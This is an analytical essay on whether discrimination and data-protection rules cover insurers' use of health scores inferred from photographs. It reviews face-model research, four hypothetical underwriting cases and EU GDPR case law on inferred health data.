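# Health inferred from photographs in insurance: whether discrimination and data-protection rules cover predictions

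## How insurers use health information, and four test cases

Insurers set prices by the claims they expect to pay, which in several kinds of insurance depend on the customer's health. They have traditionally learned about health from application forms, medical examinations and doctors' records. They could now also use machine-learning models, which can estimate a person's age, body mass, smoking status, some inherited conditions and chance of survival from an ordinary photograph, with varying accuracy. A photo-based health score is a number or label about a person's health or risk that a model computes from an image.

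Such a score is an inference, meaning information about a person that is derived from other data rather than supplied by the person or a doctor. Legislators and regulators wrote most limits on insurers with other information in mind, such as medical records, genetic tests and named traits like race. Whether those limits also cover predictions depends on how each rule defines its subject, and the answer can vary by country and type of insurance.

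### Underwriting, rating and adverse selection

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms, and in which risk class. A risk class is a group of people the insurer treats as having about the same expected cost. Rating is setting the price for a class or for an individual.

Life insurance relies most heavily on medical information. According to the NAIC's *Accelerated Underwriting*, a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, a traditional application involves a physical exam and tests of blood, urine and saliva, and can take up to a few months. Some insurers now skip the exam and use prescription histories, motor vehicle records, credit reports and predictive models instead, which can cut the wait to hours. Applicants still need a physical exam if these sources reveal too little about them. A photo-based score would fit easily into this faster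 process, since a selfie takes seconds and doesn't require a blood sample.

A numerical example shows why insurers sort people. Suppose a life insurer with no expenses or profit sells one-year policies that pay $100,000 on death. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses US death rates for 2023, a woman of 50 has a 0.303% chance of dying within a year and a woman of 58 has a 0.5815% chance. The expected claim is therefore $303 for the younger woman and $581.50 for the older. If the insurer has 1,000 customers of each age and puts them all in one class, it breaks even by charging each of them the average, $442.25.

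Half of the 50-year-olds now notice that they are paying $139 more than their expected claims, and leave. The 1,500 remaining customers pay $663,375 in premiums, but the insurer expects $733,000 in claims, so it must charge each of them about $489 to break even. That increase gives the other 50-year-olds a stronger reason to leave. Once they have all left, the price is $581.50 and only the 58-year-olds have cover.

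Adverse selection works through this arithmetic. In the usual case, higher-risk people buy more cover because they know something about their risk that the insurer does not, such as a recent diagnosis. It can also happen when the insurer knows a fact but does not use it, as with age in the example. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005), the professional standard for US actuaries who design risk classes, describes in its appendix how the assessment societies of the nineteenth century sold life insurance at rates that disregarded age, and failed. The American Academy of Actuaries (2009) applied the same reasoning to individual health insurance.

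Adverse selection is the standard argument against barring insurers from using a factor, but the argument is weaker for a photo score than for a diagnosis. The Actuarial Standards Board defines adverse selection as one party's action on information "known to or suspected by that party". An applicant who has never seen her score cannot act on it, although she may well know about the smoking or illness that the model detected. Competition probably puts more pressure on insurers to use the score. If one company uses it to offer cheap policies to healthy-looking people, a company that ignores it will tend to be left with everyone else.

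Under the 2005 standard, actuaries should show that a new risk factor correlates with expected outcomes, but they need not show that it causes them. A photo score that predicts deaths could meet this requirement. It would be harder to justify under another part of the standard, which calls for "readily verifiable observable facts that cannot be easily manipulated". An insurer can check a date of birth against a document but has no comparable way to check how old a face looks, and the applicant may be able to choose the photograph.

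A proposed revision, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, would also require a rational explanation that the link between factor and risk is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", though it still would not require proof that the factor causes the risk. That could matter for image models, whose workings are hard to explain. But the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the revision as still in development, so the 2005 text remained in force through 2025.

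### How the use of health differs by line of insurance

Life, disability and long-term-care insurers may generally ask about health and act on the answers. The IIPRC, a commission through which US states agree common product rules, includes questions on height and weight, family medical history, diseases and diagnostic tests in its *Individual Disability Income Insurance Application Standards* (2011). Member insurers also share what they learn by contributing coded information to an exchange run by MIB. Other members can search the exchange, with the applicant's authorisation, when someone applies for life, health, disability, long-term-care or critical-illness cover.

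In individual health insurance in the United States, by contrast, insurers can base premiums only on age, location, tobacco use, family enrolment and plan category, and not on health, medical history or sex, according to the federal government's consumer guide, *How insurance companies set health premiums*. *Market Rating Reforms*, from CMS, the federal agency that oversees these rules, gives default limits of 3 to 1 for age and 1.5 to 1 for tobacco. The actuaries had warned about this market in 2009, but it was still enrolling customers for 2026. Subsidies and fixed enrolment periods reduce adverse selection there, so a market can survive the loss of a risk factor if the state supports it in other ways.

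Motor insurers rarely ask about health. *Google Street View image of a house predicts car accident risk* (Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński, 2019) lists the classic rating factors worldwide as the driver's age, the car, past accidents and geography. Health can still affect driving, and the actuarial standard gives seriously impaired, uncorrected eyesight as an example of an obvious risk.

| Line of insurance | May the insurer ask about health? | May health change the price? | What a photo-based score could do |
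|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Generally yes | Generally yes | Replace or supplement the medical exam |
| Disability income | Generally yes | Generally yes | Supplement answers about illness and weight |
| Long-term care | Generally yes | Generally yes | Hint at conditions the applicant did not report |
| Individual health (US) | Not for pricing | No, though tobacco use may | Estimate a forbidden factor, or guess at tobacco use |
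| Motor | Rarely | Rarely | Bring in personal information the insurer never asked for |

Where an insurer may already ask about health, an objection to a photo score has to be about how the insurer got the information, its quality, or what other information comes with it, not just that the score concerns health.

### Three ways a rule can attach

A legal limit on insurers can apply to a kind of data (a "data rule"), a trait (a "trait rule"), or a use or model (a "use rule").

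A data rule protects a category of information, such as medical records or genetic test results, but the same fact can reach an insurer in several forms. A doctor may record body mass in a patient's file, the applicant may state height and weight on a form, or a model may estimate body mass index from a selfie. The Society of Actuaries describes one product that does this, JANUS, which the American startup Lapetus Solutions released in 2017 and which also estimates age and sex. The insurer gets roughly the same figure from all three sources, but a rule that covers only medical records applies only to the doctor's note. Some laws close this gap with a broader definition that includes information derived from other data, while others do not.

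A trait rule forbids insurers to treat people differently because of a named characteristic. New York's insurance law bars the use of race, colour, creed and national origin in underwriting, according to Akin Gump's *DFS Issues Guidance to Life Insurers on Use of “External Data”* (2019). Even if an image model neither receives race as an input nor produces it as an output, its score may be a proxy for race, a permitted variable that predicts because it stands in for that trait. Whether the rule then applies depends on whether it prohibits only deliberate use of the trait or also covers proxies and unequal results. Similarly, if a score names no disease, an applicant will struggle to show that the insurer treated her worse because of one.

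A use rule applies to what the insurer does, regardless of how the data are labelled. The New York guidance that Akin Gump summarises is also a use rule. In a 2019 letter, the state's financial regulator told life insurers not to use an external data source unless they could establish that it was not unfairly discriminatory, and not to rely on a vendor's assurance. The letter included applicants' appearance in photographs among the data with a strong potential for disparate impact (a worse average outcome for a protected group under a neutral rule). Draft guidance from the NAIC (2024) likewise suggests that regulators ask life insurers about the source data behind a score, regardless of whether the score comes from a third party or from a model.

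Use rules are therefore the most likely to cover an inferred score, but they have limits too. The 2019 letter was addressed to life insurers, so it did not cover motor insurers. A use rule may also be easy to satisfy. If it requires only actuarial justification, meaning evidence that a factor is related to expected claims, a model that predicts well enough will meet it.

### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases illustrate these differences. In all of them the image score directly affects the insurer's decision, but at least one real product uses its score more narrowly. Chubb Life (2026) has launched Life Lens in New Zealand, a smartphone face scan that estimates blood pressure, blood sugar and cardiovascular risk from light reflected off the skin. According to Chubb Life's *Life Lens Frequently Asked Questions*, the result decides only which health questions the customer must answer,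 and does not determine cover or premiums. The scan can still affect these indirectly, because a worrying result can lead to an extra question on that risk, and the insurer can take the answer into account.

In case 1, a 50-year-old woman applies for life insurance and uploads a selfie. The insurer's model estimates her age at 58, and the insurer raises her premium, although nobody disputes her date of birth.

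In *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)* (2025), Haugg, Lee and colleagues built a model that estimates age from face photographs, and treated the gap between estimated and real age as a sign of biological ageing. The gap was larger in smokers and heavy drinkers, so an estimate of how old someone looks can contain information about their habits and health.

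How much more she should pay is unclear. Pricing her policy as if she were 58 would raise the expected claim in the earlier example from $303 to $581.50. Haugg and colleagues found that, among cancer patients, ten extra years of facial age were associated with a 14% higher death rate after adjustment for real age, cancer site and other factors. At that rate, looking eight years older would raise her expected claim by about 11%, or $34, but cancer patients are a poor guide to people buying life insurance. The legal difficulty is whether "looks eight years older" counts as information about her health.

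**Case 2: the inherited syndrome.** An insurer's model flags a pattern in an applicant's face that is linked to an inherited syndrome. The applicant has taken no DNA test and reported no family history of the syndrome. The insurer might sell life or health cover, which the law often treats differently.

Clinical geneticists already have tools that suggest genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Reiter, Pantel and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, tested three of them on 4,796 images, 323 of which showed unaffected people. They entered only one frontal photograph per person. DeepGestalt listed the right syndrome among its top thirty suggestions 88% of the time, averaged across syndromes. It also listed Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, for 83% of the unaffected people.

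A geneticist can treat such a list as a reason to order a test. The insurer in case 2 relies on the flag without a test, so the applicant may be denied cover even if the flag is false. The case leaves it unclear whether information about an inherited condition is genetic information when nobody has examined any genes, and whether a rule protects people from wrong guesses as well as right ones.

**Case 3: a score without a diagnosis.** A life insurer uses a model trained on photographs and death records to give each applicant a mortality score, and declines those who score above a cut-off. Neither the insurer nor the vendor can tell the applicant which condition, if any, accounts for the score.

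The nearest research example is the second model from Haugg and colleagues, which they trained on 34,389 photographs of cancer patients to rank the patients by survival. In a separate test group, the quarter of patients with the highest scores had more than three times the mortality of the lowest quarter, after adjustment for clinical factors. The median score was 0.357 for women and 0.214 for men, so an insurer that bought a similar score could bring a sex difference into its decisions without asking anyone's sex. The applicant in case 1 can point to her real age, but here she has no stated fact to correct, and there is no named condition to which a data rule or trait rule could apply.

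**Case 4: the house.** A motor insurer uses an applicant's address to find a street-level picture of their home, and a model scores the picture. The score changes the applicant's premium. The picture shows no face or body, and the insurer says nothing about health.

This case rests on the Polish study by Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński. They took 20,000 policy records from a motor insurer and had people label the policyholders' homes by type, age, condition and other features, using Google's satellite and street-level images. Five of the seven features helped to predict claims when added to the insurer's own model. They raised the model's Gini coefficient, a measure of how well it separates high risks from low ones, from 38.2% to 40.1% on average. That is a large gain, since the insurer's existing factors had together added only about eight points over a model with none. However, the sample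 was small and the results varied between trials. The researchers expected deep learning to automate the labelling.

They also warned that a house may be a proxy for ethnicity or religion. Health rules barely apply to this case, so it mainly tests rules on proxies, external data and models. Privacy law may also apply because, as Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński point out, customers who let a company store their address have not necessarily agreed to let it store a description of their home.

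## What a photograph reveals about health, and what insurers have done with it

Cases 1 and 3 draw on FAHR-Face, a pair of models that Haugg and colleagues built at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the work in October 2026, with figures almost identical to those in the 2025 version. The study is detailed enough to show how software turns a photograph into a number about health, and where that number becomes unreliable.

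### How researchers train a face model

Haugg and colleagues trained FAHR-Face in two stages. The first used about 40.6 million photographs of some 2 million people, with no information about anyone's age or health. Software divided each photograph into 49 squares and hid three-quarters of them, and the model had to fill in the missing squares from the rest. To do this well, it had to learn regularities in faces, such as their symmetry and the usual distances between features. This stage produced a foundation model, which researchers can adapt to many tasks. It converts a photograph into a list of 768 numbers that summarise the face.

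In the second stage, the researchers added a final layer that turns the 768 numbers into one. They made two separate models this way, one adjusted using photographs of people whose ages were known and the other using photographs matched to survival records. The first stage made both models more accurate. An age model trained without it had an average error of 6.9 years on a public test set, compared with 5.1 years with it.

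A foundation model also reduces the number of labelled photographs a developer needs. *A Facial Foundation Model for Clinical Biomarker Prediction and Real‐World Mobile Deployment* describes a similar model that estimates biomarkers, which are measurable signs of health. The model still predicted well with as few as 400 training samples. An insurer with a few hundred applicants' photographs and matching laboratory results could therefore try to build its own model.

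### The age gap

The researchers trained the age model on about 750,000 public photographs of people of known age. Software compared each estimate with the person's real age and adjusted the model to reduce the average error. Old people are rare in such collections, so the researchers repeated some photographs of the oldest up to 20 times.

The age gap, which is eight years for the woman in case 1, is an odd measure of health because the model is trained to make it as small as possible. If a model guessed every age correctly, every gap would be zero, and an insurer would learn nothing from it beyond the date of birth. The gap is useful only if some of the model's errors reflect real differences in how people have aged. Much of the error is ordinary inaccuracy. The model was off by an average of 5.1 years on photographs of presumably healthy people, so a gap of eight years is not far outside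 its normal range of error.

The gap did help predict survival among cancer patients. Haugg and colleagues found that ten extra years of facial age went with a 30% higher death rate (a hazard ratio of 1.30). This fell to the 14% mentioned under case 1 once they adjusted for real age, type of cancer, treatment and other factors. The gap is only weakly useful for telling individuals apart. Someone who knew only two patients' age gaps would correctly pick which of them died first 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

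The team's earlier model, FaceAge (2025), used the same idea. The developers trained FaceAge on 58,851 healthy people and validated it in 4,906 patients with cancer, according to the review *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*. Another review, *Skin aging*, reports that the patients looked, on average, 4.79 years older than they were. Mass General Brigham announced that FaceAge had outperformed clinicians at predicting short-term life expectancy in patients receiving palliative radiotherapy, which aims to relieve symptoms.

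Later studies of FaceAge found similar results. One, summarised by the French cancer institute (Institut national du cancer), found a 26% higher death rate in patients who looked at least ten years older than their age, and a 10% lower rate in those who looked at least five years younger. Another study, of 2,276 patients who had two or more courses of radiotherapy, found worse survival in those whose faces aged faster between photographs, according to Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026).

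FaceAge, however, would be a poor choice for the woman in case 1. Its developers trained and validated it for people over 60, and Haugg and colleagues found an average error of 12.6 years on a public collection with many younger faces. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, a study of people with lung cancer, notes a similar age limit for its face model and that it did not account for sun exposure or cosmetic procedures. Such a model could overestimate the age of a roofer who has spent years outdoors. Nothing technical prevents an insurer from ignoring these limits, since FaceAge's developers have released the code and the trained model, according to the AIM Program's project page, *FaceAge*.

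### The survival score

Haugg and colleagues trained the survival model to predict the order in which patients die, without estimating their age first. They gave it photographs of radiotherapy patients, with the date of each patient's death or last follow-up. Software formed pairs in which one patient had died and the other had lived longer, and adjusted the model to give the first patient the higher score. For example, a patient who died after three months should score higher than one who was still alive after two years. If the second patient had dropped out of contact after one month, the pair would be unusable, because nobody would know who had lived longer.

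This procedure ranks people without estimating how long any of them will live. The researchers then rescaled the scores within each group of patients so that they ran from 0 to 1:

scaled score = (raw score − lowest raw score) ÷ (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

A person's scaled score therefore depends on who else is in the group. A raw score of 4 becomes 0.4 in a group whose scores run from 0 to 10, but 0.5 in a group whose scores run from 2 to 6. The insurer in case 3 could not assume that a cut-off derived from cancer patients means the same thing for life insurance applicants. *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images* (2025) also distinguishes a relative risk of death from an estimate of the years someone has left.

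The model was good at finding patients who were close to death. According to 虎嗅网's *看面相断生死，AI居然真做到了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the published study, the US test group had 3,820 patients. Of the 122 with the highest scores, 64 died within 90 days, compared with 20 of the 975 with the lowest scores. This comparison leaves out the 2,723 patients in between, who made up 71% of the group. Across all the patients, the score ranked pairs correctly 72% of the time.

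The score partly reflected facts doctors already knew. Patients who scored 0.75 or more died at almost nine times the rate of those who scored below 0.25. Adjusting for age, type of cancer, whether treatment aimed at a cure and similar facts reduced the ratio to 3.22, the threefold difference mentioned under case 3.

| Measure | US patients, before adjustment | US patients, after adjustment | Dutch patients, after adjustment |
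|---|---|---|---|
| Age gap, per extra 10 years | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Survival score, per extra 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

*Hazard ratios for death from Haugg and colleagues (2025 version). The Dutch figures adjust for fewer facts: age, sex and type of cancer.*

The Dutch figures come from 4,892 patients at a clinic in Maastricht, none of whom were in the training data. Both measures predicted survival even though the researchers had excluded people whose cancer had spread or whose treatment was palliative. This is good evidence that the association is real and not a quirk of one hospital's photographs.

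The size of the age gap was less consistent between the two groups, with a median of 4.4 years among the Dutch patients and 1.1 years among the Americans. An insurer that charged extra for gaps of five years or more would surcharge 47% of the Dutch patients and 33% of the Americans. The Dutch patients may have aged faster, or different cameras or lighting may have made their gaps larger. An insurer would have to work out which explanation was right before using the model in a new country, or even with a new phone.

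Other researchers had already found a similar association. *Deep Learning for Cancer Prognosis Prediction Using Portrait Photos by StyleGAN Embedding* (2023) predicted survival from portraits across 16 types of cancer. The share of patient pairs it ranked correctly by survival ranged from 52% in kidney cancer, barely better than guessing, to 79% in endocrine cancers.

None of this work explains why a face receives a high score. Haugg and colleagues mapped the areas of the face that most influenced each model and found that the survival score depended mainly on the skin below the eyes and the bridge of the nose. The age estimate depended more on the forehead, the temples and the folds beside the mouth. These maps show which areas influenced a score but not why, so they would not help the insurer in case 3 explain a rejection.

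### Smiling, lighting and race

An applicant may be able to choose her photograph, so it matters how much the estimate changes from one picture to the next. In Mass General Brigham's *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026), the oncologist Raymond Mak, who helped lead the study, calls the age model's consistency across lighting, expression, pose and make-up surprising. But in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph*, Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, points out that smiling or a change of lighting altered the estimate by around two years on average, and by considerably more in some cases.

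Haugg and colleagues compared age estimates from neutral and smiling photographs of 200 people and found an average difference of only 0.79 years, which was not statistically significant. But in that average, increases for some people cancel out decreases for others. When the researchers ignored the direction of the change, the average was 2.19 years for smiling, 2.35 years for lighting and 4.37 years for make-up, although they had only 26 pairs of photographs to test make-up.

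Researchers who compare thousands of patients can tolerate errors like these, but they matter more to an insurer that prices one policy from one selfie. In the Social Security Administration's table, the death rate nearly doubles between the ages of 50 and 58, a rise of about 8.5% a year. If the insurer in case 1 treats facial age as real age, a two-year change caused by a smile would alter the expected claim by about 18%. Taking several photographs under fixed conditions would reduce the problem, but would lose some of the convenience that makes a selfie attractive.

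There is also less evidence for some groups than for others. White patients made up 87.6% of the US test group for the survival model and Black patients 4.9%, or fewer than 200 people. The survival score still predicted survival among Black patients. After adjustment, a 0.1 increase in the score was associated with a 27% higher death rate among Black patients and an 18% higher rate among White patients. The age gap, however, had no significant association with survival among Black patients in the published study after the researchers adjusted for other factors, according to Bober.

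A result that is not statistically significant for Black applicants would give an insurer less evidence for surcharging them than for surcharging White applicants with the same age gap, though it would not prove that the gap is useless for them. Race can also distort prices if it is related to both the score and the risk, which is a problem for the law on proxies.

### Body mass, smoking, pulse and blood pressure

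Insurers already collect some of the facts that can be estimated from a photograph, such as body mass, which affects the shape of a face. *Face-to-BMI* (Kocabey, Camurcu, Ofli and colleagues, 2017) estimated body mass index from photographs that people had posted online. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the true values, which corresponds to about 42% of the variation between people. Newer models may do better, but scales are cheap and far more accurate. The main attraction for an insurer is that it doesn't have to ask applicants for their weight or rely on their answers.

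Haugg and colleagues found that the age gap for former smokers fell between those for current smokers and people who had never smoked, and that the gap grew with lifetime consumption. However, a difference between group averages does not provide a reliable test for whether an individual smokes, because many other things make people look old. A life insurer that doubts an applicant's answer about smoking can test urine or saliva for traces of nicotine.

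Measuring pulse or blood pressure from images of a face usually requires video. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the facial skin, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. A camera can record these changes even though people cannot see them, and software can count the beats. Blood pressure is harder to measure because the software must infer it from the shape and timing of the changes.

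Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) recorded 1,328 adults for *Smartphone-Based Blood Pressure Measurement Using Transdermal Optical Imaging Technology*. Their model's errors in estimating systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 7.3 mmHg. But all the participants had normal blood pressure, so the study could not show whether the method detects high blood pressure, which is what a life insurer would most want to know.

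### From patients to insurance applicants

Most people who apply for life insurance are well, whereas 37% of the patients in the FAHR-Face test group died during a median follow-up of about two years. Advanced cancer and its treatment can visibly change a face. Early heart disease in someone who feels healthy may be much less visible, and a model trained on cancer patients may not help detect it.

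Suppose the survival score worked equally well on healthy people. The insurer in case 3 scores 10,000 women of 50 and declines the 300 with the highest scores, who die at three times the average rate. About three of them would die within a year, and the other 297 or so would survive it but have been refused cover. The insurer could still defend the refusals on average cost, because the expected claim on a $100,000 policy would be $909 for this group, compared with $303 at the average death rate. This defence works only if the ratio found in patients also holds for applicants, which Haugg and colleagues did not test.

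Some evidence comes from outside cancer. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* cites earlier work in which a high facial age predicted death from any cause. 虎嗅网 describes two other projects. In 2020 a Chinese team detected coronary heart disease from face photographs with an AUC of 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with the disease would score higher than one without it 73% of the time. In 2026 a team in Copenhagen used phone photographs of 27,660 emergency patients and identified some high-risk people whom the usual triage had missed. These results make it more plausible that faces contain general information about health, but both projects again studied mostly patients, not insurance customers.

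Even an accurate score might add nothing to the information clinicians already have. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine-learning and healthcare laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, told *The Washington Post* that researchers still need to make the best prediction they can from that information, add the face model, and measure the improvement (reproduced in Schwitzer, 2026, *Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?*). Bober notes that the study did not record doctors' assessments of their patients' general health and fitness.

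An insurer already has the application form and sometimes prescription records, and a photograph may improve only slightly on predictions made from these. Among Dutch patients aged 60 or over, real age alone predicted death within three months with an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.66 for age estimated from a photograph of the face.

The Polish Street View study behind case 4 did run this kind of experiment, measuring how much pictures of houses improved a motor insurer's existing model. In that respect, its evidence is more relevant to insurers than the evidence on faces, even though a house seems to have much less to do with the risk. But the study measured car accidents and gives no reason to think that a house reveals its owner's health.

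### What insurers have done

Vendors have offered photo-based scores to insurers for years. Lapetus Solutions, the startup behind JANUS, marketed its facial analysis to life insurers as a faster way to assess applicants. NuraLogix, a Canadian company, sells software that estimates pulse, blood pressure and other measures from a short video of the face, and its target customers include insurers. One of its founders co-wrote the 2019 blood-pressure study. This marketing is weak evidence that the products are accurate, and even weaker evidence of how any insurer treats its applicants.

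A few insurers have used the technology with customers. In 2017 Legal & General America introduced SelfieQuote, which estimated a person's age, sex and body mass index from a selfie and used them to give an indicative price for life insurance. An indicative price is a form of advertising, and the customer still had to apply in the ordinary way. Chubb Life's Life Lens goes further by making the face scan part of the application, but the scan directly affects only which health questions the applicant is asked.

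The best-known controversy involved claims handling. Lemonade, an American insurer that deals with customers largely through an app, asked them to explain their claims in a video. In May 2021 the company wrote on Twitter that its AI analysed these videos for signs of fraud and could pick up "non-verbal cues" that traditional insurers missed. Many readers took this to mean that software was judging customers' honesty from their faces, and perhaps rejecting claims as a result.

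Lemonade deleted the posts within days. It said the phrase had poorly described its facial recognition software, which it used to flag claims that the same person had submitted under different identities. It denied using, or trying to build, AI that rejects claims because of people's physical features. Customers sued that August, alleging that the company had collected their facial data without proper consent. Lemonade agreed in 2022 to pay $4 million to settle, so no court decided what the software had measured.

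The Lemonade episode is poor evidence about photo-based health scores, though it is often mentioned in discussions of AI in insurance. It concerned fraud, and Lemonade was not accused of estimating anyone's health. It does show how hard it is for outsiders to check what an insurer does with customers' videos. The public learned about the video analysis because the company boasted about it, and then had to rely on the company for the correction.

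There is almost no public evidence of an insurer raising a premium or refusing cover because of a score from an applicant's face. Insurers may hardly ever do this, which would be sensible given the state of the research. But they also rarely publish their underwriting models, and someone who receives a high quote usually can't tell whether a photograph contributed to it. New York's 2019 letter suggests that the regulator took the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how many companies were using such scores.

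## Health data and biometric data under European data-protection law

A customer can rely on European data-protection law as soon as an insurer handles her data, without proving that a photograph raised her premium. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. The United Kingdom kept a nearly identical version when it left the EU. In both places, a selfie attached to an insurance application is personal data, and so is a score the insurer computes from it.

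The GDPR has much stricter rules for special category data, which includes health data, than for other personal data. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies. A photo-based score might fall under Article 9 as health data or as biometric data.

### What the GDPR counts as health data and biometric data

Article 4 defines "data concerning health" as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health "which reveal information about his or her health status". Recital 35, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, extends this to past, current and future health and to disease risk, whether the information comes from a doctor, a device or some other source. Recitals guide courts without binding them, but the definition itself does not require a diagnosis or a medical record.

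Biometric data must result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and must "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. The standard example is the list of numbers that face-recognition software uses to match one picture with another. Article 9 covers biometric data only when someone processes them to identify a person uniquely.

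Under Recital 51, photographs should not "systematically" count as special category data, because they are biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. An insurer therefore processes biometric data when it runs software to match a selfie to a passport, but not when it only stores the selfie. This reasoning concerns only biometric data, so it leaves open whether a photograph can be health data.

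### The Court of Justice on inferred information

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind courts in every member state, considered inferred information in a dispute over anti-corruption rules. Lithuania required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The head of one such organisation, whom the court called OT, filed no declaration and challenged the commission's decision against him. The published data would have included the name of his spouse or partner. A spouse's or partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce the couple's sexual orientation from it.

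In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU held that publishing the name was processing of special category data. Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. "Concerning" seems to require a more direct link, so deductions about health might have received less protection than deductions about politics. The court rejected that reading, partly because the definition of health data contains the word "reveal". The case was not about anyone's health, but the court relied on the definition that matters most for photo-based scores.

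Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, arose after Germany's competition authority ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook accounts with data about users' visits to other websites and apps without their consent. Some of those sites concerned health, politics or dating. The court held that Meta processes special category data if the information it collects about such visits can reveal a protected fact about the user or someone else. It added that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

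Lindenapotheke (C-21/23) concerned health data. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke*. To order, customers entered their names, delivery addresses and details of the medicines they wanted. A competitor sued under unfair-competition law, arguing that the pharmacist needed customers' consent to process health data.

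Fratini (2024) reports that Advocate General Szpunar, who gave the court an independent opinion before it ruled, thought these orders were not health data. His test required more certainty about the customer's health than an order for such a medicine provides. People buy painkillers for relatives or to keep at home, and many of these medicines treat ailments that almost everyone has at some point.

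The court disagreed, concluding that the orders are health data even if the medicines are meant for the customers "only with a certain degree of probability and not with absolute certainty" (quoted in Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*). According to *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, it is enough that someone can link the product, its therapeutic use and an identifiable person.

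The Lindenapotheke judgment does not settle every question about probability. The uncertainty there was mainly about who would take the medicine, whereas with a photo-based score it is about whether the person has the condition. Still, it would be odd to protect a guess based on a purchase of hay-fever tablets and not one based on the customer's own face. It would be especially odd because an insurer that computes a score has drawn a conclusion and recorded it, while Amazon's customers had only supplied facts from which someone might draw one.

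### When a photograph becomes health data

A literal reading of OT would make almost every clear photograph of a face health data. The court extended Article 9 to data that are "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, and models such as FAHR-Face can extract some information about survival from an ordinary portrait. Staff directories and school photographs would then need an Article 9 exception. It is hard to believe that the court intended this, and Recital 51 suggests that the legislators did not.

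The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on common guidance, took a more workable position in its 2019 guidelines on video cameras. Footage of someone who wears glasses or uses a wheelchair is not automatically special category data, but Article 9 applies if the footage is processed to deduce special category data. This is somewhat at odds with the court's later statement in the Meta case that the company's aim does not matter. The two are compatible if the aim is irrelevant only when the company's data already reveal something sensitive.

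On that view, when a picture becomes health data depends on why the insurer asked for it. If the insurer wants a selfie to score the applicant's health, collecting the selfie is the first step of obtaining health information, and Article 9 probably applies from the upload. If it wants a picture only to confirm her identity, the picture becomes health data when somebody runs a health model on it. The insurer would then also have to explain why it was using the picture for a purpose it had not mentioned, since Article 5 of the GDPR restricts using personal data for new purposes.

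When a photograph becomes health data can affect what the insurer may keep. Suppose an applicant uploads a selfie for scoring and abandons the application before the model runs. If the picture was health data from the moment of upload, the insurer needs an Article 9 exception to store it, and so does any vendor that keeps it to improve a model. If only the score is health data, the ordinary rules apply to the picture. The court has not decided this point.

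### Wrong guesses and scores without a diagnosis

Under the Meta judgment, Article 9 can apply to the syndrome flag in case 2 even if the flag is wrong. This makes practical sense, because if Article 9 covered only correct inferences, the insurer would have to find out whether the applicant had the syndrome before it knew which rules applied to the flag.

It is harder to say how weak an inference can be and still reveal something about a person's health. DeepGestalt, one of the tools that Reiter and colleagues tested, listed Angelman syndrome for 83% of unaffected people. Even if it also listed the syndrome for everyone who had it, a listing would raise a person's probability of having it by a factor of only about 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.83). The probability would still be tiny because the disorder is so rare. Under Szpunar's test, this would almost certainly not be health data. The court set no minimum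 probability, but one could argue that a flag this weak does not reach even "a certain degree" of probability.

The stronger argument is that the flag in case 2 is still health data, because a note in an applicant's file that she may have a named syndrome is about her health, however poor the evidence for it. It would make little sense to give an insurer fewer duties because its model is inaccurate. Separately, the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets the applicant demand corrections.

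The mortality score in case 3 is probably health data even though it contains no diagnosis, but the court has never ruled on such a score. A chance of death is not always health data. The Social Security Administration's table gives every woman of 50 the same 0.303% chance, and if that figure were health data, her date of birth would be too. But the insurer in case 3 gives different scores to women of the same age because their faces differ, and it uses the differences to predict who will die. That is information about the future state of their bodies, which Recital 35 covers. An insurer could object that some deaths are accidental, or that the model might respond to poverty or to the quality of a phone's camera. But a score that reflected only such things would be a poor reason to decline someone for life insurance, and an insurer that defends the score as a measure of mortality risk can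 hardly deny that it concerns health.

Similar reasoning applies to the age estimate in case 1. When a shop uses software to check whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol, the software only estimates her age. The insurer already knows the applicant's age and uses the gap between her estimated and actual age only as a sign of her health. That gap is therefore probably health data, even though the same number would not be health data in the shop. After the Meta judgment, ordinary error in the estimate does not exclude it from Article 9.

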